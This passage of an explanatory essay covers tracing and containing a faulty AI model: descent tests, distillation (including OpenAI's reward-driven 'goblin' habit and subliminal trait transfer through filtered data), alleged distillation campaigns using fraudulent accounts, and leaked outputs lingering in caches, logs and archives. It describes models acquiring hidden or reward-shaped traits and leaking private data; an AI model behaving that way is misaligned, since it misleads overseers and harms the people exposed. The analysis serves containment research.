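Suppose the site also holds 100 real descendants, and the test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate finds 90 of them. Company A would have about 1,950 matches, and fewer than 5% of them would be real. If it contacted all the uploaders, most of the warnings would be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million, it would probably have no false matches.

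It is hard to establish such a low false-alarm rate by trying a test on known examples. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used contained 672 unrelated pairs. Even if a test gave no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.45% by the rule of three, which means up to around 8,300 false matches in Company A's search. The same models also appear in many of the pairs, so the real uncertainty is greater. In the training-order test, the false-alarm rate follows from the shuffling rather than from a benchmark, so a p-value of 10^−8 is believable.

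Running that test on every model would be slow. Based on the timings Kuditipudi and colleagues report, checking 100,000 passages on a model with 6.9 billion weights takes about seven and a half minutes on one A100 chip. At that speed, testing 1.86 million models would take more than 230,000 hours. Company A could instead screen the models with a faster test and run the training-order test only on the matches. If 1,860 models matched, testing them would take about 230 hours.

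Weight comparison is one option for the first stage. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with eight billion weights each would cost $30 in computing, excluding downloads. Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generation models on 23 November 2026, so screening them all at that rate would cost about $13,000.

A two-stage search reduces false matches but cannot recover descendants that the first stage misses. A strict threshold in the second stage also misses some. With a threshold of 10^−8, Company A would have rejected six of the fine-tunes in the researchers' experiment, although testing more passages might have brought some of them below the threshold.

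### Estimating how many descendants are missing

Company A can search twice and compare the lists to estimate how many descendants it has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

As an illustration, suppose one search finds 60 descendants and a second, independent search finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second search found 30 of the 60 already known, or half. If it also found half of all the descendants, its 50 finds imply a total of 100. In general:

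estimated total = (first search × second search) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different models, so the estimate is that 20 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that every descendant has the same chance of appearing in a given search. A copy on a hospital's private server has no chance of appearing in either search, so the estimate would be 100 whether there were no private copies or 10,000. The figure of 20 unseen models therefore estimates only how many more the same kinds of search could find, and the real number of missing descendants is probably higher.

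A similar error can occur with public models if some are much easier to find than others. Suppose 50 popular descendants each have an 80% chance of appearing in each search, and 150 obscure ones each have a 10% chance. Each search would find about 55 models, and about 34 would be on both lists, most of them popular. The formula would give about 90 when the true number is 200.

Other errors push the estimate up, such as false matches that appear on only one list, or searches that look in different places and so rarely find the same models. Company A can reduce the number of false matches by confirming every match with the training-order test. It has no comparable way to correct for private copies, because their number doesn't affect what either search finds.

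Descent tests only work on models that somebody has already found. If the p-value is low enough, Company A can show that a model came from its training run, and then test whether it recites the letters. But however many models it tests, it cannot show that it has found every descendant. Company A could reasonably say that by 1 June it had found 80 descendants on Hugging Face and contacted their uploaders. If it claimed that these were all the descendants, a single new match would prove it wrong.

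## Distilled copies and models trained on another model's outputs

Company B's model contains none of Company A's weights, so a test for shared weights would correctly find none. But Company B trained it on several million answers from Company A's large model, and a fault can pass from one model to the other through those answers.

To train a student this way, a developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers. Software removes answers that are wrong, badly formatted or unsuitable, and the student learns to predict the rest. If a saved answer contains the discharge letter and the filter misses it, the student trains on the letter. A common behavior passes to the student more easily than a rare leak. If the teacher flatters users in one answer out of 20, a set of five million answers contains 250,000 examples of flattery.

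A teacher can also influence a student without writing any of the student's training data. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, then train the second model to earn higher grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. If a grader prefers flattering answers, the student may learn to flatter.

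### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless habit in OpenAI's models shows how a fault can get into later training data. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

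The habit of mentioning goblins became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one option, "Nerdy", were to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so on average they had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

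OpenAI then compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as training went on, mentions of the creatures without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

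OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring Nerdy reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.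 The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

This instruction suppresses the habit but does not remove it from GPT-5.5's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the mentions of creatures back. The company does not report how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reused answers, or whether the model inherited weights from an earlier one. The case therefore shows that outputs showing the fault entered a later model's training data, but not that they alone caused the fault in that model.

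This fault was unusually easy to measure, because OpenAI could count a word in its users' conversations, compare the rate between settings, and search its training data for it. OpenAI still took several months and several model releases to find the cause, and by then the next model was in training. Flattery has no single word to search for, so a developer has to rely on graders, which miss some cases and may have the same fault.

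Even with goblins, it was hard to decide what to remove. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, so a filter for goblins and gremlins alone would have missed them. Most uses of "frog", though, were legitimate. A filter for flattery would have the much harder task of separating praise that a user's work deserves from praise that it doesn't.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

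A filter can also remove every visible sign of a trait and still let it through. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, such as wolves.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
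3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a student on those numbers, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each, and count the answers that mention wolves.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal even though its training data contains no words. The teacher and student start as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models had different starting points.

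One explanation is that a model uses the same internal numbers for many things, so a preference for wolves slightly changes which digits it picks. A student that starts with the same weights can imitate those digits by making a similar change, which also makes it prefer wolves. Nief and colleagues cite supporting work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect disappeared when they excluded the few positions where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits.

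The student's training method also matters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For each table of weights W₀, the new table is:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are two narrow tables, and r is their width, called the rank. α sets the size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8 the developer trains only 65,536 numbers.

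Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank they tried. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It occurred in models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1.

The student's system prompt made an even larger difference. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32, for a Qwen model that mentioned them 8.9% of the time before training:

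| System prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. The researchers traced much of the effect to single words in the prompt. When they switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen", the preference mostly disappeared.

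Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Their conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unknown whether the same limits apply there.

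### How far a filter supports a containment claim

If a developer filters a teacher's answers and finds no trace of a fault in what remains, the student did not learn the fault from any text the filter can recognise. This is useful evidence about the discharge letter, because a student can't easily learn a patient's name and date of birth from answers that don't contain them, and students in the subliminal experiments picked up simple preferences rather than long passages of text. Company B could search its training set for the letter, remove every match and retrain. The main risk is that the search would miss a paraphrase or translation.

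Filtering is weaker evidence about behaviour. The filter in the wolf experiment let only numbers through, as intended, but this could not show that the student would be free of the preference. The student also has to be tested with the system prompt it had during training. An outsider who does not know that prompt could get many clean answers in a row from a student that has the trait.

Subliminal learning needs a shared starting model, so this risk is greatest inside one company. Company B built its own model, so subliminal learning from Company A's answers is unlikely. It is more likely if Company A uses its faulty model to write training data for a repaired version of the same model. The need for a shared starting model also fits the earlier finding that students trained from random weights mostly do not pick up what a teacher's answers leave out.

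Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own distillation research, in which a student model became better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers it learned from contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. Filtering all the biology out of the answers would therefore not rule out that the student had gained dangerous ability in biology. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the student.

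### Companies accused of copying

Many developers distil their own models, and some use other companies' models openly. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. The 2026 accusations are against companies that allegedly collected answers secretly and against the provider's terms.

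In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five. The periods differ, so the last column converts the figures to a daily average:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
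|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

At this scale, even a very rare fault would probably reach the student. If a distiller collected 151 million answers from Company A's model, and the model leaked the letter at the claimed limit of one in ten million answers, the collection would contain about 15 copies of the letter.

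OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before it stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

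The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September, three American security agencies named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

Moonshot has denied that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, quotes the head of its enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, who attributed the improvement to an original architecture. When a White House official claimed that the company had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model, Moonshot team member Randy Xia pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The timing is a fair objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but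 not to Anthropic's later allegation, which covers exchanges from May onwards and mainly concerns Claude Opus.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusation when TechInformed reported it, and Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In an earlier statement, the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

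Outside opinion is divided on whether Kimi K3 was trained on other models' outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi says distillation from Claude clearly explains part of the model's performance, but nowhere near all of it.

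To show that a student inherited a fault, an investigator would have to establish that a company collected the answers, that it trained a particular model on them, and that the fault survived the training. Anthropic's evidence is strongest on collection. In February it said it had linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It also says that Alibaba used the answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Outsiders cannot check this without Alibaba's training records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. None of the statements contains evidence that a specific fault in Claude or GPT appeared in a student.

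### Recognising a student from its answers

Without those records, an investigator can look for signs of the teacher in the student's answers. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues tested how well this works. Their parent search covered five students that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The search looked for the Qwen or Llama model that had supplied each student's starting weights, not for the teacher, R1. It narrowed down the family but usually missed the exact parent.

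The researchers also repeated the search with the true parent missing from the list of candidates. In all five cases, the method ranked another model from the same developer first. An investigator who did not know the parent was missing could easily have accepted the wrong model.

Finding the teacher was harder still. Wu and colleagues sent their 250 short prompts to DeepSeek-V3, which they used as the teacher, and sampled the first word or word fragment of its answer 24 times for each. They then measured how often 13 smaller models agreed with its most common choice. These are some of the results:

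| Model | Known student of DeepSeek | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 85% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | No | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 53% |

As a group, DeepSeek-V3's known students did not stand out from other models in how often they agreed with it. Assigning the label "student" at random would produce a difference at least this large 13% of the time. Several models from other Chinese developers agreed with DeepSeek-V3 as often as its students did, possibly because they had learned from similar data.

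The comparison was more informative when the researchers knew how the student behaved before distillation. The Llama student agreed with the teacher 79% of the time, ten percentage points more than the Llama model it came from. Company A could run the same comparison on Company B's model only if it had the pre-distillation version, which Company B may never have released.

A service can also resemble another company's model because it is secretly using that model. Anthropic alleges that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anyone testing Kimi through that service could have been testing Claude instead, and might have concluded that Kimi had inherited one of Claude's faults. That fault could have disappeared as soon as Moonshot stopped forwarding requests. Testers can avoid this mistake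 by running the model's weights themselves, if the developer has released them.

### Warning and testing the students

Company A can check Company B's model for the letter without first proving that the model is a student, by sending it the held-out prompts it used on its own repaired model. If Company B's model outputs the letter, and the letter was never public, answers from Company A's model are the most likely source. A clean run is weaker evidence, especially if Company A does not know Company B's system prompt.

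Company B could do much more, because it can search its training set for the letter, count the copies, and test the model with its usual prompts. But it has to know there is a problem, and it needs enough detail to search for the right text without Company A exposing the patient again. If Company B bought the answers under its own name, Company A can contact it.

Warning a company that collected answers secretly is much harder. Fraudulent accounts carry false names, and the account holder may be a reseller. Anthropic reports that some resellers save and sell transcripts of their users' exchanges with Claude, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought some. Even a complete list of the accounts that received the letter would therefore miss companies that got it second-hand. A company that denies copying also has little reason to act on a warning, because deleting the letter from its training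 data would mean admitting where the data came from.

Developers share information about distillation with one another. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about the July campaign. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the American agencies recommend more of this sharing, better detection, and changes to the answers given to suspected distillers. These measures are meant to stop copying. A warning about an inherited fault would need different information, such as which answers were faulty and when the model gave them.

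Better defences also don't stop distillers from training new models on answers they already have. EconoTimes reports that, in early results, Anthropic's new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. This reduces the risk from faults in future versions of Claude.

The collected answers may also contain private information that the teacher never learned. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Some conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If a student repeated one of those names, Anthropic could not have prevented it by cleaning Claude's training data, because the name came from a user's prompt.

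Other developers can train on a student model's outputs in turn. If Company B's model learned the letter and a third company trained on that model's answers, the third company's model could learn the letter too, even if the company had never dealt with Company A. Company A might find that model by testing popular services for the letter, but its customer records would give it no reason to look there.

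## Outputs that stay in caches, logs and archives

Replacing Company A's model changes only the answers users receive from then on. It doesn't alter stored copies of the answer that revealed the patient's letter in March. Those copies may remain in Company A's own systems, on websites, on users' devices and in any training sets that other companies have built from the model's answers.

### Where copies of one answer end up

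Suppose the user who received the letter also shared the conversation through a public link, and somebody saved the answer to a document collection that an assistant searches. The same text could then be in nine places:

| Place | Who controls it | What deletion means | Evidence of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response cache | Company A, or a customer with its own cache | Clearing the entry or letting it expire | The operator's cache records |
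| Conversation history | The user, who asks, and Company A, which deletes | Removing the chat from the account and later from the company's systems | The user can see only that the chat has left the account |
| Assistant memory | The user and Company A | Removing saved notes as well as the chat | The list of notes, if the product shows one |
| Application logs | Company A, and customers that keep their own | Erasing the entries or letting them expire | Retention settings and deletion records, which outsiders rarely see |
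| Backups | Company A and its hosting provider | Overwriting old backups or destroying their decryption key | Backup schedules, key records and trial restores |
| Search index | The search engine, often at the website owner's request | No longer listing the page | A search, but only for the phrases tried |
| Web archive | The archive | Hiding the page or erasing the file | A lookup, which cannot tell hiding from erasing |
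| Retrieval store | Whoever runs it | Removing the document and everything derived from it | Test questions and a search of the store |
| Users' own copies | Each user | Every user deleting every copy | The users' word |

A response cache saves answers so that the service doesn't have to run the model again for the same prompt, or sometimes for a similar one. If the cache still holds a bad answer from before the repair, the repaired model will appear to be faulty, and if it holds a harmless answer, a faulty model will appear to be repaired. Testers therefore need to bypass the cache when testing the model, and check the cache separately.

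An assistant's memory may contain a note such as "the user is asking about a patient with HIV". If the software stores notes separately from chats, deleting the chat leaves the note in place, and a search for the exact words of the original text will not find it.

Backups are difficult because their purpose is to undo deletions. Removing one record from a large backup is usually impractical, so companies wait until a newer backup replaces it. If Company A has to restore the old backup before then, the letter will come back unless the company has kept a list of deletions to repeat. A company can avoid this by encrypting each user's records with a separate key and destroying the key when the user asks for deletion. The records then become unreadable in every backup, unless someone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

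Lightcap (2025) explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that a deleted chat leaves the user's account immediately and that OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. The user can see that the chat has left their account but has to trust OpenAI to delete it permanently.

### Shared chats that stayed online

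In 2025, ChatGPT users could choose to make a shared conversation discoverable by search engines. Many who did so did not understand what they had agreed to. OpenAI withdrew the option at the end of July because of the risk of accidental sharing, and told Search Engine Land that it was working to remove the chats that search engines had already indexed.

The number of exposed ChatGPT conversations found depended on where people looked. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500. Slashdot's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a dataset of around 100,000, a figure OpenAI did not dispute. According to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index, but 110,000 complete conversations remained in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web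 pages.

The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked for these pages to be excluded, and that the archive would probably agree if it did. Exclusion would stop the public from viewing the pages there, but might not erase the archive's files. It also would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, including the dataset of 100,000 chats.

The archive also held chats from other companies' chatbots. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* and Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible* (2025) give similar combined totals.

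A similar problem affected Claude in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a particular search phrase brought up shared conversations on Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counts at least 200. The phrase stopped working within days, but Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, found that many of the links still opened for anyone who had them. Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* adds that copies had already circulated, and that a different search still listed Artifacts, the small apps and documents that people make with Claude. Some users probably meant to publish their Artifacts, so that list does not prove the clean-up failed, but a check limited to the reported phrase could have missed other exposed pages.

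Anthropic told Nolan that it does not give search engines lists of shared chats, and that third parties may archive whatever users make public. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said search engines can find a chat only after someone posts its link where they can see it. But Tech2's *Claude’s private chats turned up on Google* notes that about 600 Claude conversations had already appeared in search results in September 2025. Some developers argued that Anthropic should block the indexing of shared links by default. Clearing the 2025 results did not stop shared chats from appearing in search again.

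### Private code that Copilot could still read

A search engine may keep copies of the pages it indexes, and an AI assistant may be able to read those copies after people no longer can. The security company Lasso discovered this with one of its own GitHub repositories, which it had briefly made public by mistake. Afterwards, GitHub returned an error to outsiders who tried to open the repository. ChatGPT's answers sometimes indicated that it existed but included none of its contents, while Microsoft Copilot returned data from it. The likely source was a copy that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved while the repository was public.

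Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the company then measured the problem:

1. It listed the repositories belonging to organisations that had been public at any point in 2024.
2. It tried to open each one on GitHub, and kept those that someone had since deleted or made private.
3. It searched Bing for saved copies of their pages.
4. It scanned those copies for passwords, access keys and the names of internal software packages.

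Lasso recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations and found more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. Lasso sells AI security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but its method is specific enough for others to repeat.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity. Within two weeks of Lasso's report, it removed the links to Bing's saved pages and blocked public access to the site that held them, but Copilot could still read the pages. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso used Copilot to recover code from a repository that GitHub no longer showed. Someone who tested the fix only by trying to open the saved pages would have concluded that it had worked.

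Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace any exposed keys, which makes the old ones useless wherever copies remain. This is the best remedy for leaked passwords because it doesn't require finding every copy. It doesn't work for the discharge letter, because the patient cannot replace her diagnosis.

### Deleting facts from a retrieval store

A company that runs its own retrieval store can delete the letter directly, but an assistant may still work out the contents from what is left. Raeesi and Roed (2026) studied this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, using a language model trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C."

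The researchers asked the model about each fact under three conditions. They first asked with the complete database. They then deleted the fact, along with every entry that stated it under other names, and asked again with the database switched on. Finally, they asked with the database switched off, so that a correct answer could come only from the model's weights. They ran 12,228 tests of deletion, using 13 databases and six ways of wording the questions.

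With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests. With it on, the result depended on what else the database contained:

| Database | Contents | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | 54.6 million facts | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | One plain entry for each fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
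| Collision | Base, plus similar facts with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Base, plus reworded facts with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the Noise database, deleting the entry for the U.S. capital left another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government". The software retrieved that entry, and the model gave the deleted answer.

The percentages are shares of all the tests, including those on facts the model had failed to give even before deletion. After deletion, the model gave about two-fifths as many correct answers as before with the Noise database, but less than one-sixtieth as many with the released one. Some of the correct answers may have been coincidences, because the software returned the closest remaining entry even when nothing matched well. A question about one athlete's sport could retrieve another athlete who played the same sport.

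A hospital's retrieval store could easily repeat the same information across documents. If the hospital deletes a patient's discharge letter but keeps a referral to an HIV clinic and a pharmacist's note, an AI assistant could recover the diagnosis from either one. Retrieval software also usually splits documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing the meaning of each, so the hospital has to delete the passages and lists as well.

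Raeesi and Roed suggest extending each deletion to entries that are close in meaning, or storing alternative names as pointers to a single record. The first approach could remove records the hospital needs, since letters about two patients with the same illness may be very similar.

The audit used one small model, with 382 million weights, and 12 databases that the researchers built, each holding only about 100 to 240 facts. The near-zero result for the weights came from a model designed to keep facts out of them, unlike Company A's model.

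### Keeping logs to find out who was affected

Company A needs its logs to find out which users received the letter, how often the model leaked it and when the leaks began. If it deletes them immediately, it cannot identify the people it may have a duty to notify, but while it keeps them, it has a searchable store of leaked medical records that an intruder could steal or a court could demand.

Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no logs. According to Lightcap, OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers of business customers using its Zero Data Retention service. This protects well against later exposure, but if OpenAI discovered a leak, it would have no stored answers from these customers to search and would depend on their own records.

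The two needs conflicted directly in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it had used their articles, while OpenAI was deleting some of those logs under its normal policy and at users' request. In January 2025, the magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). In its later answers, OpenAI did not say whether it had done so or would do so without a court order.

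On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API without a Zero Data Retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that the demand conflicted with its privacy commitments and appealed. In the meantime it complied, storing the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

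The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the requests came from. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September.

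A user in New York who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from their account while OpenAI kept a copy. OpenAI had announced that it was keeping deleted chats, but the user could not have known this from the chat's disappearance alone.

Logs can also become evidence about a repair. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter could not have shown how often the model had reproduced such texts before. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court had already upheld an order for a sample of 20 million de-identified logs from the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. De-identification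 is harder when the model's answer leaks someone else's data, such as a patient's name, because that data stays in the log after the user's name is removed.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the filing cites an OpenAI employee's testimony and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters. These are one side's allegations, but the dispute matters for containment because outsiders usually cannot check a company's claim that it cannot search its own records.

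Company A could reduce the conflict by searching its logs once, recording which accounts received the letter and when, and then deleting the answers. But it could not search them again if it learned of another leaked letter. It could instead keep the full logs in a restricted system for a fixed period, which would preserve more evidence but leave the patients exposed for longer.

### Searching for what is left

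A company can test its deletion process with planted markers. Company A would create a fake discharge letter containing a long random string that exists nowhere else, put it through the same systems as a real answer, and confirm that its search tools can find the string. It would then delete the letter in the usual way and search again. If the string turns up in a log or a restored backup, the process has failed.

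If Company A plants 300 markers and finds none after deletion, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of similar deletions could still fail, assuming the search would have found any marker that remained. A search for an exact string also misses paraphrases, translations and screenshots. Because a marker planted in April can only test the process, Company A has to trace the answer from March by searching for details in the real letter, such as the patient's hospital number.

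People outside the company can search public indexes. The researcher whose work Obsidian Security describes found archived chats through the Wayback Machine's public query service. A match is strong evidence that a copy remains, but a search that finds nothing can be badly misleading, as publishers discovered with Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive AI developers use for training.

Many publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. The journalist Alex Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its content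 was gone.

Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes the old ones inaccessible through its public tools. It says it designed those tools for searching, not for "legal confirmation" of removal. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that its storage records show no changes to the content files since 2016. The articles were still in those files, but the search tool didn't show them because it covered only what was in the index. Press Gazette reports that lawyers for a publishers' group are examining whether Common Crawl's statements about removal were misleading. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denies lying to publishers.

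A company can also issue a deletion receipt, a signed and dated statement of what it deleted and from which systems. If a copy later turns up in one of those systems, the receipt is evidence against the company. But the receipt may be false, or the company may have overlooked a backup. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* notes that even retraining a model from scratch cannot show an outside observer that the data is gone, and the same is true of erasing a file.

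The receipt must also identify the deleted text without revealing it. It can do this with a hash of the text combined with a secret random value. Without that value, someone could recover a short text, such as a name and a diagnosis, by hashing likely combinations until one matched. If a dispute arises, the company can reveal the value to an auditor.

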